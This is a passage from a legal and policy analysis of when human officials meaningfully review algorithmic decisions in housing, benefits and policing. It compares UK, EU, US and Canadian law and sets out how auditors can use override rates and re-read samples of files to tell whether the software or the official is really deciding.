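All these disputes concern what the human did at the end of the process. The Court of Justice created a second basis for legal challenges in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit information agency.

A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA supplied a score for how likely she was to repay. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision and that SCHUFA had only supplied the score. A German court in Wiesbaden, which found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case, asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

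The Court said yes, provided that the third party who receives the score "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract with the person. It gave "decision" a broad meaning and was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender counted as making the decision, it would have to explain that decision without knowing how the score worked, while the agency that did know would owe no explanation.

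A public body that buys risk scores from an outside supplier could give its officials full authority to depart from them. If officials almost never do, the score itself may already be the decision, even though an official signs it afterwards. Both the supplier and the public body may then be in breach of Article 22.

It is less clear how far the ruling applies beyond its facts. The Court did not define "draws strongly", and frequent agreement with a score does not establish it. The ruling also concerned contracts, which fits a tenancy better than an asylum claim, though the Court's broad notion of a decision does not seem to depend on there being a contract. The case also involved two organisations, one that calculated the score and one that used it. A council that calculates its own score knows how it works and can be required to explain it, so the gap that worried the Court is smaller.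 Even so, it would be strange if an authority could avoid the ruling by bringing the model in-house.

A later judgment, in a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, concerns a person's rights once a decision counts as automated. After an automated credit check, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result, and that a formula alone would not be enough. The judgment strengthens the rights of people subject to automated decisions but does not change the SCHUFA test for when a decision counts as automated.

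Neither ruling binds British courts, which may take account of EU judgments made since Brexit but don't have to follow them. The ICO's chapter starts from the human's role and has no equivalent of "draws strongly", although its concern with profiling could lead to similar conclusions.

### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Its new Article 22 would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of when such decisions are permitted. It would also have made clear that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken the same decision. Both changes would have made the definition of human involvement less important without altering it.

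The member states have shown little support for the proposal to change Article 22. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that campaigned against the change, reports that the proposal no longer appeared in a draft of the first compromise text from the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws. A Council note shows that work on a second compromise text was under way by a meeting on 24 April 2026. The part of the package that concerns AI law moved faster and reached a provisional agreement on 7 May. By June the two parts had "diverged sharply", according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

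The European Parliament must also agree before a compromise text in the Council can become law. Meanwhile, the existing restriction still applies, and *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) described it as current law in October.

### The American question: how much does the output weigh?

The White House Office of Management and Budget, which sets management rules for federal agencies, took a different approach in its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum requires agencies to treat an AI use as high-impact if the output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect on matters such as a person's rights, safety or access to public services.

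A system can be high-impact even when an official makes the decision, because a conscientious official can still use its score as a principal basis, as a doctor can use a blood test for a diagnosis. The agency has to test a high-impact system before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and give those affected a way to appeal. If the agency cannot comply, it has to stop using the system or obtain a waiver from its own chief AI officer.

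The American approach avoids the main weakness of the European one, which lets an authority shed duties by adding a reviewer. Its own weakness is that "principal" is vague. One output among six might or might not qualify, and the agency that wants to use the tool makes the first judgement. M-25-21 lists kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, but an agency can rebut the presumption by finding that the output isn't a principal basis for the decision.

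Critics think the Department of Homeland Security draws the line in its own favour. Its immigration agencies use software to find people, match faces and rate risks. Critics often cite the Hurricane Score, which Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses to estimate how likely someone it supervises outside detention is to abscond. The department usually says that such tools inform its officers, who make the decisions. In September 2024 more than 140 organisations asked the department to drop AI tools that they believed could not comply with an earlier White House memorandum, which already used the "principal basis" wording.

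The department's answer would carry some weight under UK or EU law, but it is irrelevant under M-25-21, because nobody disputes that officers make the decisions. The department has used a lower standard elsewhere. A 2023 directive barred staff from treating a face recognition match as the "sole basis" for enforcement action. An officer who relies on a match and one quick confirming glance satisfies that directive, even though the match is plainly the principal basis for his action. The critics can show that the tools exist and that the decisions are serious, but they can't show how much a score influences those decisions without data the department holds on how often, and in which cases, officers depart from it.

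### Sixty applications an hour

Suppose a council uses software to score applications for social housing from 0 to 100. The software bases each score on income, current housing, medical letters and past tenancies, and recommends priority status for anyone who scores 70 or more. A housing officer called Marsh sees the score, the recommendation and a button that opens the file. She may change any recommendation and must confirm each one before a letter goes out, and she approves 60 applications an hour.

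On paper, Marsh meets three of the ICO's criteria: she reviews applications at the right time, can influence the outcome, and has authority to alter it. The council could prove her training, another criterion, with a certificate and a syllabus. The fifth criterion, considering the relevant data, is harder to meet because she has one minute per application. If a typical file takes six minutes to read, she could read at most ten of the sixty she handles each hour, so she cannot have considered the relevant data in the other fifty.

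Under British law, therefore, most of her approvals are solely automated. They are also significant, since the ICO gives access to housing support as an example of a legal effect. The model reads medical letters, and health information is special category data, so the council needs to do more than notify applicants. It would need either their explicit consent or both a law that requires or authorises the automated decision and a recognised condition of substantial public interest. (The third route, a contract, does not fit an application for priority.) Otherwise, the council cannot lawfully continue as it is.

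EU law leads to the same conclusion, both because Marsh routinely applies automated results with little sign of influencing them and because the council draws strongly on the score. An American federal agency running the same scheme would have to class the tool as high-impact, because the decision has almost no basis other than the score.

The three tests part company when the facts change.

| What Marsh does | UK, on the ICO's draft | EU, Article 22 and SCHUFA | US, M-25-21 |
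|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms each recommendation in a minute without opening the file | Solely automated | Solely automated | High-impact |
| Reads five files properly each hour and clears the other 55 on the score | Human involvement in the five only | Probably the same | High-impact |
| Reads every file with the score in view and nearly always agrees | Probably meaningful | Uncertain: she may still draw strongly on the score | Probably high-impact |
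| Reaches her own view of every file before she sees the score | Meaningful | Probably outside Article 22 | Probably not high-impact |
| Confirms in a minute a total from a points table that councillors adopted | Uncertain: the system may only be applying a human rule | Probably solely automated | Probably not covered, because the rules are all written by people |

In the second row, Marsh spends half an hour on five files and about 33 seconds on each of the other 55. This could be a sensible use of an expert's time, but a spot check of five files does not give the other 55 applicants a careful review of their own. How she picks the five raises separate problems, which belong with the discussion of systems that select cases for attention.

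A well-run office should worry most about the third row. Marsh now takes seven minutes a file and agrees with the model 97% of the time. British law probably counts her as meaningfully involved, so her applicants lose the safeguards in Article 22C. But if she has simply learned to trust the score, a mistake in it would still affect nearly all of them. An American agency would probably keep the same tool under its high-impact rules. A European court would have to find out whether she has drawn strongly on the score, which neither her rate of agreement nor her time per file can show.

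Even a rate of 60 files an hour doesn't prove that Marsh's involvement wasn't meaningful. If the council first sent every complicated file to someone else and left her with applicants who had a court eviction order and three children's birth certificates, a minute might be enough to check everything that mattered. No British or EU rule sets a minimum review time. In a dispute, the council's best evidence would be a log showing which documents she opened and why she sometimes disagreed. If the log was empty, that would be the applicant's best evidence.

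## What duties apply when an official does take part?

Suppose Marsh spends seven minutes reading each file but agrees with the score 97% of the time. Under British law, her involvement would probably count as meaningful, so her applicants would lose the Article 22C safeguards, including the right to contest the decision.

Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that these safeguards do not apply when an official takes part, even where AI materially influences the result. (He is not the Aziz Huq who proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.) This gap does harm when the official protects people less well than a right to contest would. If Marsh has learned to trust a faulty score, her applicants are worse off than people whom a computer refuses outright, because those people at least learn that the decision was automated and can challenge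 it. Marsh's applicants keep their other data protection rights, such as the right to a copy of their data, but otherwise depend largely on public law, the rules by which courts control public bodies.

### Decisions that belong to the official

English judges who review a public body's decision ask whether the body had the power to make it, followed a fair procedure and stayed within the range of reasonable responses. They don't usually ask whether the decision was the best one. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, Lord Sales (2025) considered how each of these rules would apply to AI. He is a justice of the UK Supreme Court, though his lecture doesn't bind any court.

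If Parliament gives a decision to a particular body, that body needs legal authority to hand it to someone else. The 1943 case *Carltona* allows civil servants to decide in a minister's name, but Sales warns against assuming that this permission extends to software. An official may take advice as long as the adviser doesn't dictate the result.

In *Lavender*, a 1970 planning case, the housing minister had a policy of refusing permission to dig gravel on good farmland if the agriculture minister objected. The agriculture minister objected to one company's application, so the housing minister refused it. The court quashed the refusal because the policy had in effect given the decision to a minister with no power to make it. A council that told Marsh to follow the score unless its data team agreed otherwise would risk making the same mistake.

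An authority also acts unlawfully if it fetters its discretion, which means applying a policy so rigidly that it stops considering individual cases. In *British Oxygen* (1971), a ministry that gave grants for industrial equipment refused to pay for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen, which had spent about £4 million on gas cylinders at roughly £20 each, challenged the refusal. It lost because a ministry may have such a policy as long as it will listen to anyone with something new to say.

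The rule against fettering discretion covers some systems that data protection law may miss. Under the ICO's draft, a program that adds up points from a table adopted by councillors may not count as making a decision. The council would still break the law if the statute gave it discretion and the council never considered an exception. Sales thinks courts may find automation unsuitable for powers that call for case-by-case judgement, and may accept AI there only as an aid, for example to alert an official to possible problems.

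Neither rule forbids Marsh to agree with the software 97% of the time. Courts increasingly value consistency, as Sales notes, and sometimes let people insist that a public body apply its own policy to them. Software may apply a policy more evenly than tired staff. AUSPUBLAW cites the law professor Adam Samaha, who defends some rubber-stamping as a way for overworked officials to reach decent decisions without using too many resources. English law is stricter, at least where the statute leaves a real choice. Sales's examples of improper delegation include a Home Secretary who acted as a "rubber stamp" on other people's advice.

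In his view, a public authority could lawfully use AI if the official can show that she really oversees it, has the power and competence to change the decision, and has considered all the relevant data. This is close to the ICO's test for meaningful involvement, so an official who passes one test will usually pass the other. The rules on delegation and fettering therefore give little protection to people in the safeguards gap, because the official in their case has already passed the ICO's test. These people need a rule about the quality of the information the official relied on.

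Part of that rule already exists, since an official must consider everything the statute requires her to consider and ignore what it excludes. She can break this rule by neglecting the rest of the file in favour of a score, or by using the score for a purpose its designers never intended, such as treating a fraud score as evidence that an applicant is lying about her health. Sales wants courts to examine whether the official considered how the system's inputs relate to the purpose of the decision, how accurate the system is in live use, how important the factors outside it are, and how uncertain the link is between its inputs and its prediction. Marsh will find almost none of this information in an applicant's file, so somebody has to investigate the software.

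### Tameside and the software

The duty to find out comes from a dispute about grammar schools. In 1976 a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, abandoned its predecessor's plan to replace selective schools with comprehensives. This left it only a few months to select pupils, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Education Secretary thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the old plan.

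The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against the minister. Samiul Huq explains that Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but hadn't established whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without them.

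Later courts have applied the duty leniently. In 2014 the Plantagenet Alliance, a group that included distant relatives of Richard III, argued that the Justice Secretary should have consulted more widely over where to rebury the king. The court held that the authority decides how far to inquire, and that judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. This is a version of the *Wednesbury* standard, the usual English test of irrationality, so a claimant doesn't win by showing that further inquiry would have been sensible. However, the Court of Appeal confirmed in *Balajigari* (2019) that the wider an authority's discretion is, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

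Samiul Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the authority must inquire into the system as well as the applicant. It should find out whether the output is relevant to the question the official must decide under the statute, how often it is wrong, and for whom. How much it must inquire depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the system.

Homelessness decisions show why an authority needs to know both things. English councils owe more to a homeless person who is "vulnerable", for example because of mental illness. The official has to judge whether the person would cope much worse without a home than an ordinary person would. Suppose a council buys software that predicts each applicant's chance of an emergency hospital admission within a year. An official reads a man's file, sees a low score and finds that he is not vulnerable. But a man with severe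 depression may avoid doctors, and his score may be low because his medical record is empty. Even an accurate prediction of hospital admission can be a poor guide to whether someone is vulnerable.

Suppose the council then buys software that does predict vulnerability, and the supplier reports 92% accuracy on 1,000 past cases. In 100 of those cases, the person's main difficulty was mental illness. If 50 of the 80 errors fall in this group, the software is wrong in half of these cases and in about 3% of the others. An official who knows this, and not just the overall accuracy, can set the score aside for the one applicant in ten whose main difficulty is mental illness and give it more weight for the rest.

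Paul Craig, who wrote the textbook *Administrative Law*, thinks the duty to inquire should be more demanding where AI contributes significantly to a decision. He doubts that the *Wednesbury* standard is strict enough and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Samiul Huq replies that the existing standard can meet this concern, because when an authority relies substantially on a recommendation, information about the system may become so central that deciding without it is irrational.

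The two approaches would probably lead to different results where a council had made some inquiries but not enough. A judge applying *Wednesbury* might accept that a reasonable council could be satisfied with the 92% figure, whereas a judge following Craig could insist on the breakdown. Huq's version is easier for courts to adopt because it needs no new test, but it gives applicants less protection in such cases.

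Judges may already be moving in Craig's direction. In *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy*, Kumar-Banerjee (2026) reads a recent case as placing a heavier duty of inquiry on the Home Secretary in some decisions to detain migrants than lawyers had thought applied. But detention takes away a person's liberty, so the case is weaker support for stricter review of housing or benefits decisions.

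Public authorities in Britain must also have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, and this duty can require them to check their software for bias. South Wales Police used cameras that compared faces in a crowd with a watchlist, and an officer reviewed each possible match before anyone acted on it. In the *Bridges* case in 2020, the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached the equality duty because it had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. Neither the officer's review nor the manufacturer's wish to keep its training data secret relieved the force of that duty.

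The equality duty would probably apply to the homelessness software too, since severe mental illness usually counts as a disability. *Tameside* would also protect groups that equality law doesn't cover, such as people with few official records, and would require the council to consider whether the software suits the statutory question. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* treats both doctrines as possible ways to challenge public bodies that fail to collect information about how their systems work overall. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) uses public law and the equality duty to assess two Home Office tools.

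Marsh can't test a model in seven minutes, and a reasonable court wouldn't expect her to. Her council could test it before use, repeat the tests after each update and tell her where the score tends to be unreliable. *AI in local decision making*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, warns that a council may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain the origin, relevance or quality of key inputs.

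The supplier often has that information. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, objects that powerful AI companies pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to identify the risks. A council that accepts Huq's argument should get the error rates for each group before it signs the contract.

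### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, divides duties of this kind between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that normally count as high-risk, including assessing eligibility for public benefits, examining asylum applications and helping judges apply the law.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

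The Article requires that overseers be able to do all these things, but it doesn't measure whether they do them. A provider could meet much of the Article with a clear screen, an override button and a warning about over-reliance, even if no official ever used the button. The Article requires actual human checks only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, border control and asylum.

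Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers. In the southern appeal office, for example, a provider can warn an official about over-reliance, but only the office can give her more than eight minutes for a file.

*Article 26* requires a public authority deploying the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The authority must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and not use it unless it is in the EU's register. It must also suspend the system if there is reason to think that even using it as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. "Support" could include enough time to read a file, which would make the southern office's eight minutes a breach.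 But the Article sets no minimum time, and it leaves authorities free to organise their own staff.

Article 26 also narrows the gap left by British law. It requires an authority that uses an Annex III system to tell people about it, even if the system only assists with the decision. If an official bases a decision on the system's output and the decision significantly affects someone, that person can also ask under Article 86 for a clear explanation of the part AI played. Once these duties take full effect, an applicant for housing in Dublin should be able to learn that a score existed and how it contributed to the decision, whereas Marsh's applicants may never learn that they were scored.

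A provider can avoid most of these duties through an exemption in paragraph 3 of *Article 6*. It covers systems on the Annex III list that pose no significant risk because they do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
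- perform a task that is only preparatory to an assessment.

The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies, but must document its reasoning and register the system. A system that profiles people is always high-risk, so Marsh's scoring software could not qualify. The provider of a tool that summarises files might argue that the tool only does preparatory work, but a summary that omits page 31 can determine the outcome of Dana's appeal.

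The law firm Freshfields reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a component of a larger system stays outside the high-risk category only if it is genuinely separable, does strictly procedural or preparatory work, and contributes nothing to the high-risk purpose. On that reading, a summariser built into a tool that also drafts decisions would probably count as high-risk.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. They now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. The rules cover a system that was on the market or in use before that date only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even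 if the design hasn't changed.

A benefits agency that introduces a newly developed scoring system in January 2028 must therefore comply at once, while one that installed its system in 2026 could have until August 2030. The deadline depends on when the first unit of a product reached the EU market, so an agency could install an unchanged copy of a 2027 product in 2029 and still get the later deadline. A supplier that replaced the language model inside its product might well lose the extra time, since the replacement could count as a significant design change.

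The same regulation weakened a duty that already applied. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They must now "take measures to support" that understanding, without having to guarantee that any particular person reaches a given level.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers most federal departments, makes the official's role depend on how much harm a decision could do. A department completes a questionnaire that places its system at one of four impact levels, from level I for brief, reversible effects to level IV for irreversible ones. At levels I and II, the system may decide without an official. At levels III and IV, officials must take part at defined points and a human must make the final decision. Other duties, such as explanation and outside review, also increase with the level.

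The Directive applies to systems that support an official's decision as well as those that make it, so adding a reviewer doesn't exempt a department from its duties. It lets departments reserve their officials for cases with more at stake. But the impact level doesn't depend on whether the official's judgement affects the outcome, so Ames, who confirmed all 100 recommendations, could make the final decision at level IV.

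### Who can enforce these duties?

| Duty | Who owes it | How it is enforceable |
|---|---|---|
| Not to delegate or fetter a decision, and to consider relevant matters | English public authorities | A court can quash the decision |
| To inquire into the AI system under *Tameside* | English public authorities | A court could quash the decision if it accepted Samiul Huq's argument |
| To investigate possible discrimination by the software | British public authorities | A court can declare a breach, as in *Bridges* |
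| To design for oversight (Article 14) | Providers in the EU market | Regulators can order changes or impose fines |
| To appoint competent, supported overseers (Article 26) | Deployers in the EU | Regulators can act, but each member state decides how far it fines public bodies |
| To tell people about the AI and explain its role (Articles 26 and 86) | Deployers in the EU | The person can demand it, with remedies that depend partly on national law |
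| To have a human make the final decision at levels III and IV | Canadian federal departments | Mainly the government itself, because the Directive is a policy |

The duties that would most help Marsh's judgement concern her time, her training and the testing of the software. They fall mostly on management, and an individual applicant has little power to enforce them. Samiul Huq's argument is valuable because it would let a claimant go to court over the testing of the software.

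The claimant would still need evidence. As Sales explains, English public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, although some statutes impose one. Judges in these cases seldom order disclosure of documents and rely instead on the authority's duty of candour to explain the relevant facts. The claimant normally has at most three months to start a judicial review, so an applicant who doesn't know that Marsh saw a score is unlikely to challenge its use in time. Public Law Project's *Public law litigation in the automated state* had recorded 55 algorithmic tools in British administration by 2025 and warns of a lack of judicial scrutiny.

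Sales would apply the duty of candour before a case begins and extend the time limit more readily. Where there are signs of a systemic fault, he suggests requiring the authority to explain how the system works. Even then, a successful claimant usually wins only a fresh decision. In judicial review, the court must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the error. The council would argue that Marsh would have refused the application without the score, and its own records might be the only evidence either way.

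The Joint Committee on Human Rights calls the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and wants an AI Bill and a new regulator. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, includes a project on automated decisions by public bodies in its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025). It thinks a legal framework for these decisions could "reasonably be described as the most significant current challenge in public law", according to Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects*. It will examine whether new legislation is necessary. SCL's *Law Commission announces fourteenth programme of reform* reports that the Commission's definition of automated decision-making includes systems with varying degrees of human input, so its proposals could cover officials like Marsh as well as systems that decide alone.

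## How can an auditor tell who is really deciding?

Marsh spends seven minutes on each housing application and agrees with the software's score 97% of the time. Her applicants can't easily find out whether she or the software decides, because the evidence is in the council's systems. An auditor from the council, a regulator or an outside firm can read the logs and test the staff.

An auditor can't tell who is really deciding from the council's description of its process alone. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines a public register entry for Avola, a rule-based tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city assess welfare claims. The entry describes the caseworkers' discretion over the final decision. City staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups then mapped the system in workshops and identified hazards that the register alone would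 not have revealed, such as people being unable to contest a wrong decision. Only eight people took part, so they may have missed other hazards.

An auditor has to measure what officials do. The easiest figure to get is the override rate, which only requires counting the cases where an official's decision differs from the AI's recommendation.

### Two offices that override 4% of cases

Suppose a tool recommends a grant or a refusal in 1,000 cases and is right in 900 of them. Officials in each of two offices use the tool on these cases and override it 40 times. In the first office, 30 overrides fix errors and 10 reverse correct recommendations, so 920 cases end right. In the second office, the overrides are random. Since nine in ten recommendations are right, about 36 of the 40 overrides reverse a correct recommendation and only four fix an error. About 868 cases end right, and claimants as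 a group would have done better if officials had accepted every recommendation.

The override rate is 4% in both offices. That rate is consistent with 860 correct decisions if every override was a mistake, or 940 if every override was sound.

To tell the offices apart, the auditor needs the two rates from the earlier formula: d, the detection rate for wrong recommendations, and f, the false override rate for correct ones. With p again as the tool's accuracy:

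final accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)d

p(1 − f) covers the correct recommendations officials leave alone, and (1 − p)d covers the wrong ones they fix. In the careful office, d is 30 out of 100, or 30%, and f is 10 out of 900, or about 1.1%, so the two terms add up to 0.89 + 0.03 = 0.92. In the random office, d and f are both 4%, because random overrides reject right and wrong recommendations at the same rate.

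Officials improve on the tool only if (1 − p)d is greater than pf, as explained earlier. Dividing both sides by f(1 − p) gives the ratio they need:

d / f > p / (1 − p)

At 90% accuracy, the right-hand side is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so officials must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. At 99% accuracy, they must be more than 99 times as likely. The actual ratio is 27 in the careful office and 1 in the random one.

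### When the tool improves

If the careful office buys an upgrade that is right 99% of the time and its officials still wrongly reject 1.1% of correct recommendations, they will spoil about 11 results in every 1,000 cases, more than the ten errors they could catch. They might adapt by overriding less, but people who expect the tool to be right may also check less and so catch a smaller share of its errors.

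The upgrade also makes the audit harder, because ten errors in 1,000 cases are too few to measure how well officials catch them. Without a measured detection rate, planners have to assume one. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of American food assistance, tests several assumptions. If human reviewers correct 60% of the real errors that AI flags, combining AI-guided and ordinary review brings 24 jurisdictions to the target, while AI-guided review alone brings 17. If they correct all of them, the figures are 27 and 21.

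The override rate becomes useful once the auditor knows how often the tool is wrong. If the tool makes 100 errors and officials override it 40 times, at least 60 errors go uncorrected, even if every override is right. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns software engineering, recommends comparing the override rate with the error rate and concludes that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing its output. That conclusion is too strong for small caseloads, because an official who handles 200 cases will probably never see an error if the tool is wrong once in 1,000.

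Where the tool recommends an amount, the auditor should also measure the size of each override. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which people overrode the tool's recommendations but made smaller adjustments to those with larger errors.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that every case has a right answer and that the auditor can find it. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten annotators rated the same 50 suspected errors by a clinical AI. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement, they scored 0.28 on whether the decision contained an error and 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable. Benefits officials may agree more often, particularly about earnings. But where the statute leaves discretion, two officials can lawfully reach different outcomes, and the auditor can't count either outcome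 as an error. The auditor can still find out whether the official's own view affected the outcome, because that doesn't require knowing the right answer.

An average override rate can also hide unfairness. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which concerns private employers, found that hiring managers considered the scores and responses of successful candidates but rejected low scorers with a click. An auditor should therefore measure the override rate separately for recommended grants and recommended refusals. Suppose the tool recommends refusal in 300 of the 1,000 cases, and only two of the 40 overrides are in that group. The override rate for recommended refusals is then below 1%, and the other 38 overrides all turned a recommended grant into a refusal.

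The formula also does not measure whether anyone can answer for the decision. If accuracy is the only criterion, the council should remove Marsh as soon as her ratio falls below the threshold, even if nobody else could explain a refusal to the applicant.

### Override rates in Poland and Spain

In 2014 Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. Software assigned the profile from 24 pieces of data, and staff could change it. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that staff changed it in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most lacked the time to consider the result in detail, and they feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

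The 1% override rate is much stronger evidence of replacement when combined with the fact that many job centres found the Polish tool useless. Attentive staff might rarely override an excellent tool, but this one was poor. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that it used unreliable data, misapplied a psychometric model and had a formula that its designers had fitted to their own assumptions instead of to the results of their analysis. In the government's evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work.

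Practice also varied widely behind the national figure. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many areas the computer made the final decision, while in others the profile was one part of a broader assessment. Sometimes staff adjusted the result to suit the unemployed person's wishes. They could also influence the score before it was calculated, because they had to match a person's spoken answers to a list of options, including 22 for the main obstacle to finding work. An official who picked a different option could change the profile without recording an override. In *Profiling the unemployed*, Niklas concludes that the degree of automation depended above all on how people used the system. *How context matters* (2025), a later study of the same tool, attributes the quality of oversight to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

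Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2018 because the government, not parliament, had decided which data the system could use. The government abolished it the following year.

Spanish police use a tool called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. In September 2025, the EDPS cited an external audit that found that officers followed the tool's recommendation in 95% of cases, though that rate may have changed since the audit. An auditor would want to know whether officers raised or lowered the risk level in the other 5%, because wrongly lowering it may leave a woman without protection, while wrongly raising it mostly wastes police time.

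Catalan prisons use RisCanvi to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. If officials override a high score and release a man, his later conduct is some evidence of whether they were right. But if they follow the score and keep him in prison, nobody learns what he would have done, so outcomes alone can't show an auditor how many wrong high scores the officials failed to correct.

### Quasi-automation

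*Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) examines quasi-automation, where a person only rubber-stamps an automated result. One of Wagner's examples is police who search air passengers after software has analysed booking records and social media. An officer could in theory ignore a lead, but Wagner thinks this highly unlikely because the police also use the searches to check and refine the software. The officer is then personally liable for a search selected by the software. Wagner also cites a 2014 estimate that an EU border guard has 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. He described processes where a person spends only three to five seconds looking in evidence to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca.

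Wagner proposes seven criteria for spotting quasi-automation. Quasi-automation is more likely if the person has little time, few qualifications, little support or incomplete information, or if she has to adapt to the system instead of the system adapting to her. It is also more likely the more legal liability she bears, since the organisation may be keeping her mainly to take the blame. She should also have the authority to change decisions and use it regularly. If she rarely disagrees with the machine, Wagner considers her authority highly likely to be insufficient.

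This last criterion is too strict for accurate tools. A perfect official working with a tool that is right 99% of the time would disagree with it in 1% of cases, about as often as the Polish staff did. Rare disagreement is a good reason to investigate an office, but it doesn't prove that the tool is really deciding.

Similarly, the EDPS recommends that organisations presume automation where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The organisation should then treat the system as if it ran by itself and provide effective oversight, including an interface that makes the official think critically. The EDPS states that its paper offers no legal interpretation, so the presumption gives Marsh's applicants no new rights.

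The British regulator came closer to a legal presumption in 2019. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes its warning that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with the AI and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output. When agreement is routine, the authority therefore has to prove that the review was genuine. This seems right because the authority has the logs and the applicant doesn't, although even an authority with a good tool and careful staff will have to pay to prove it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, wants agencies to show empirical evidence that their proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

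### Re-reading a sample

An auditor can estimate the two rates most directly by deciding some of the cases again. In the careful office, the auditor could re-read all 40 overrides and a random 300 of the 960 cases where officials agreed with the tool. He would find 30 good overrides and 10 bad ones, and would expect about 22 errors among the 300 agreements, which implies about 70 in all 960. Officials therefore caught 30 of the tool's roughly 100 errors. Because the auditor re-read only a sample of the agreements, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 40%. Re-reading the 340 files would take about 40 hours at seven minutes each.

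The errors an official misses are all among the cases where the official agreed with the AI, but many audits would look only at the overrides, because they stand out in the log. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, recommend auditing a sample of agreements for this reason. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for samples that contain no errors. The auditor needs about 3/q files to support a claim that the error rate is below q, so 300 error-free files support a claim that it is below 1%.

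Auditors should select the case files themselves, since the office might choose tidy ones, and read them without seeing the software's score or the official's decision. Otherwise they may defer to the software, as the official may have done. Even a careful review can't recover facts that nobody collected. For example, if the agency never asked an applicant what the hazard in a warehouse was, her file will still look complete.

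Appeals are an easier way to find errors, but a biased one. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that people may fail to object because they don't know the procedure or fear the consequences, so a small number of appeals is weak evidence of good decisions.

### Asking for the official's view first

An auditor can re-read the files to check whether decisions were right, but this won't show whether the official or the score produced them. To find out, the auditor can hide the score until the official has read the file and recorded a decision, then show the score and see whether the official changes that decision.

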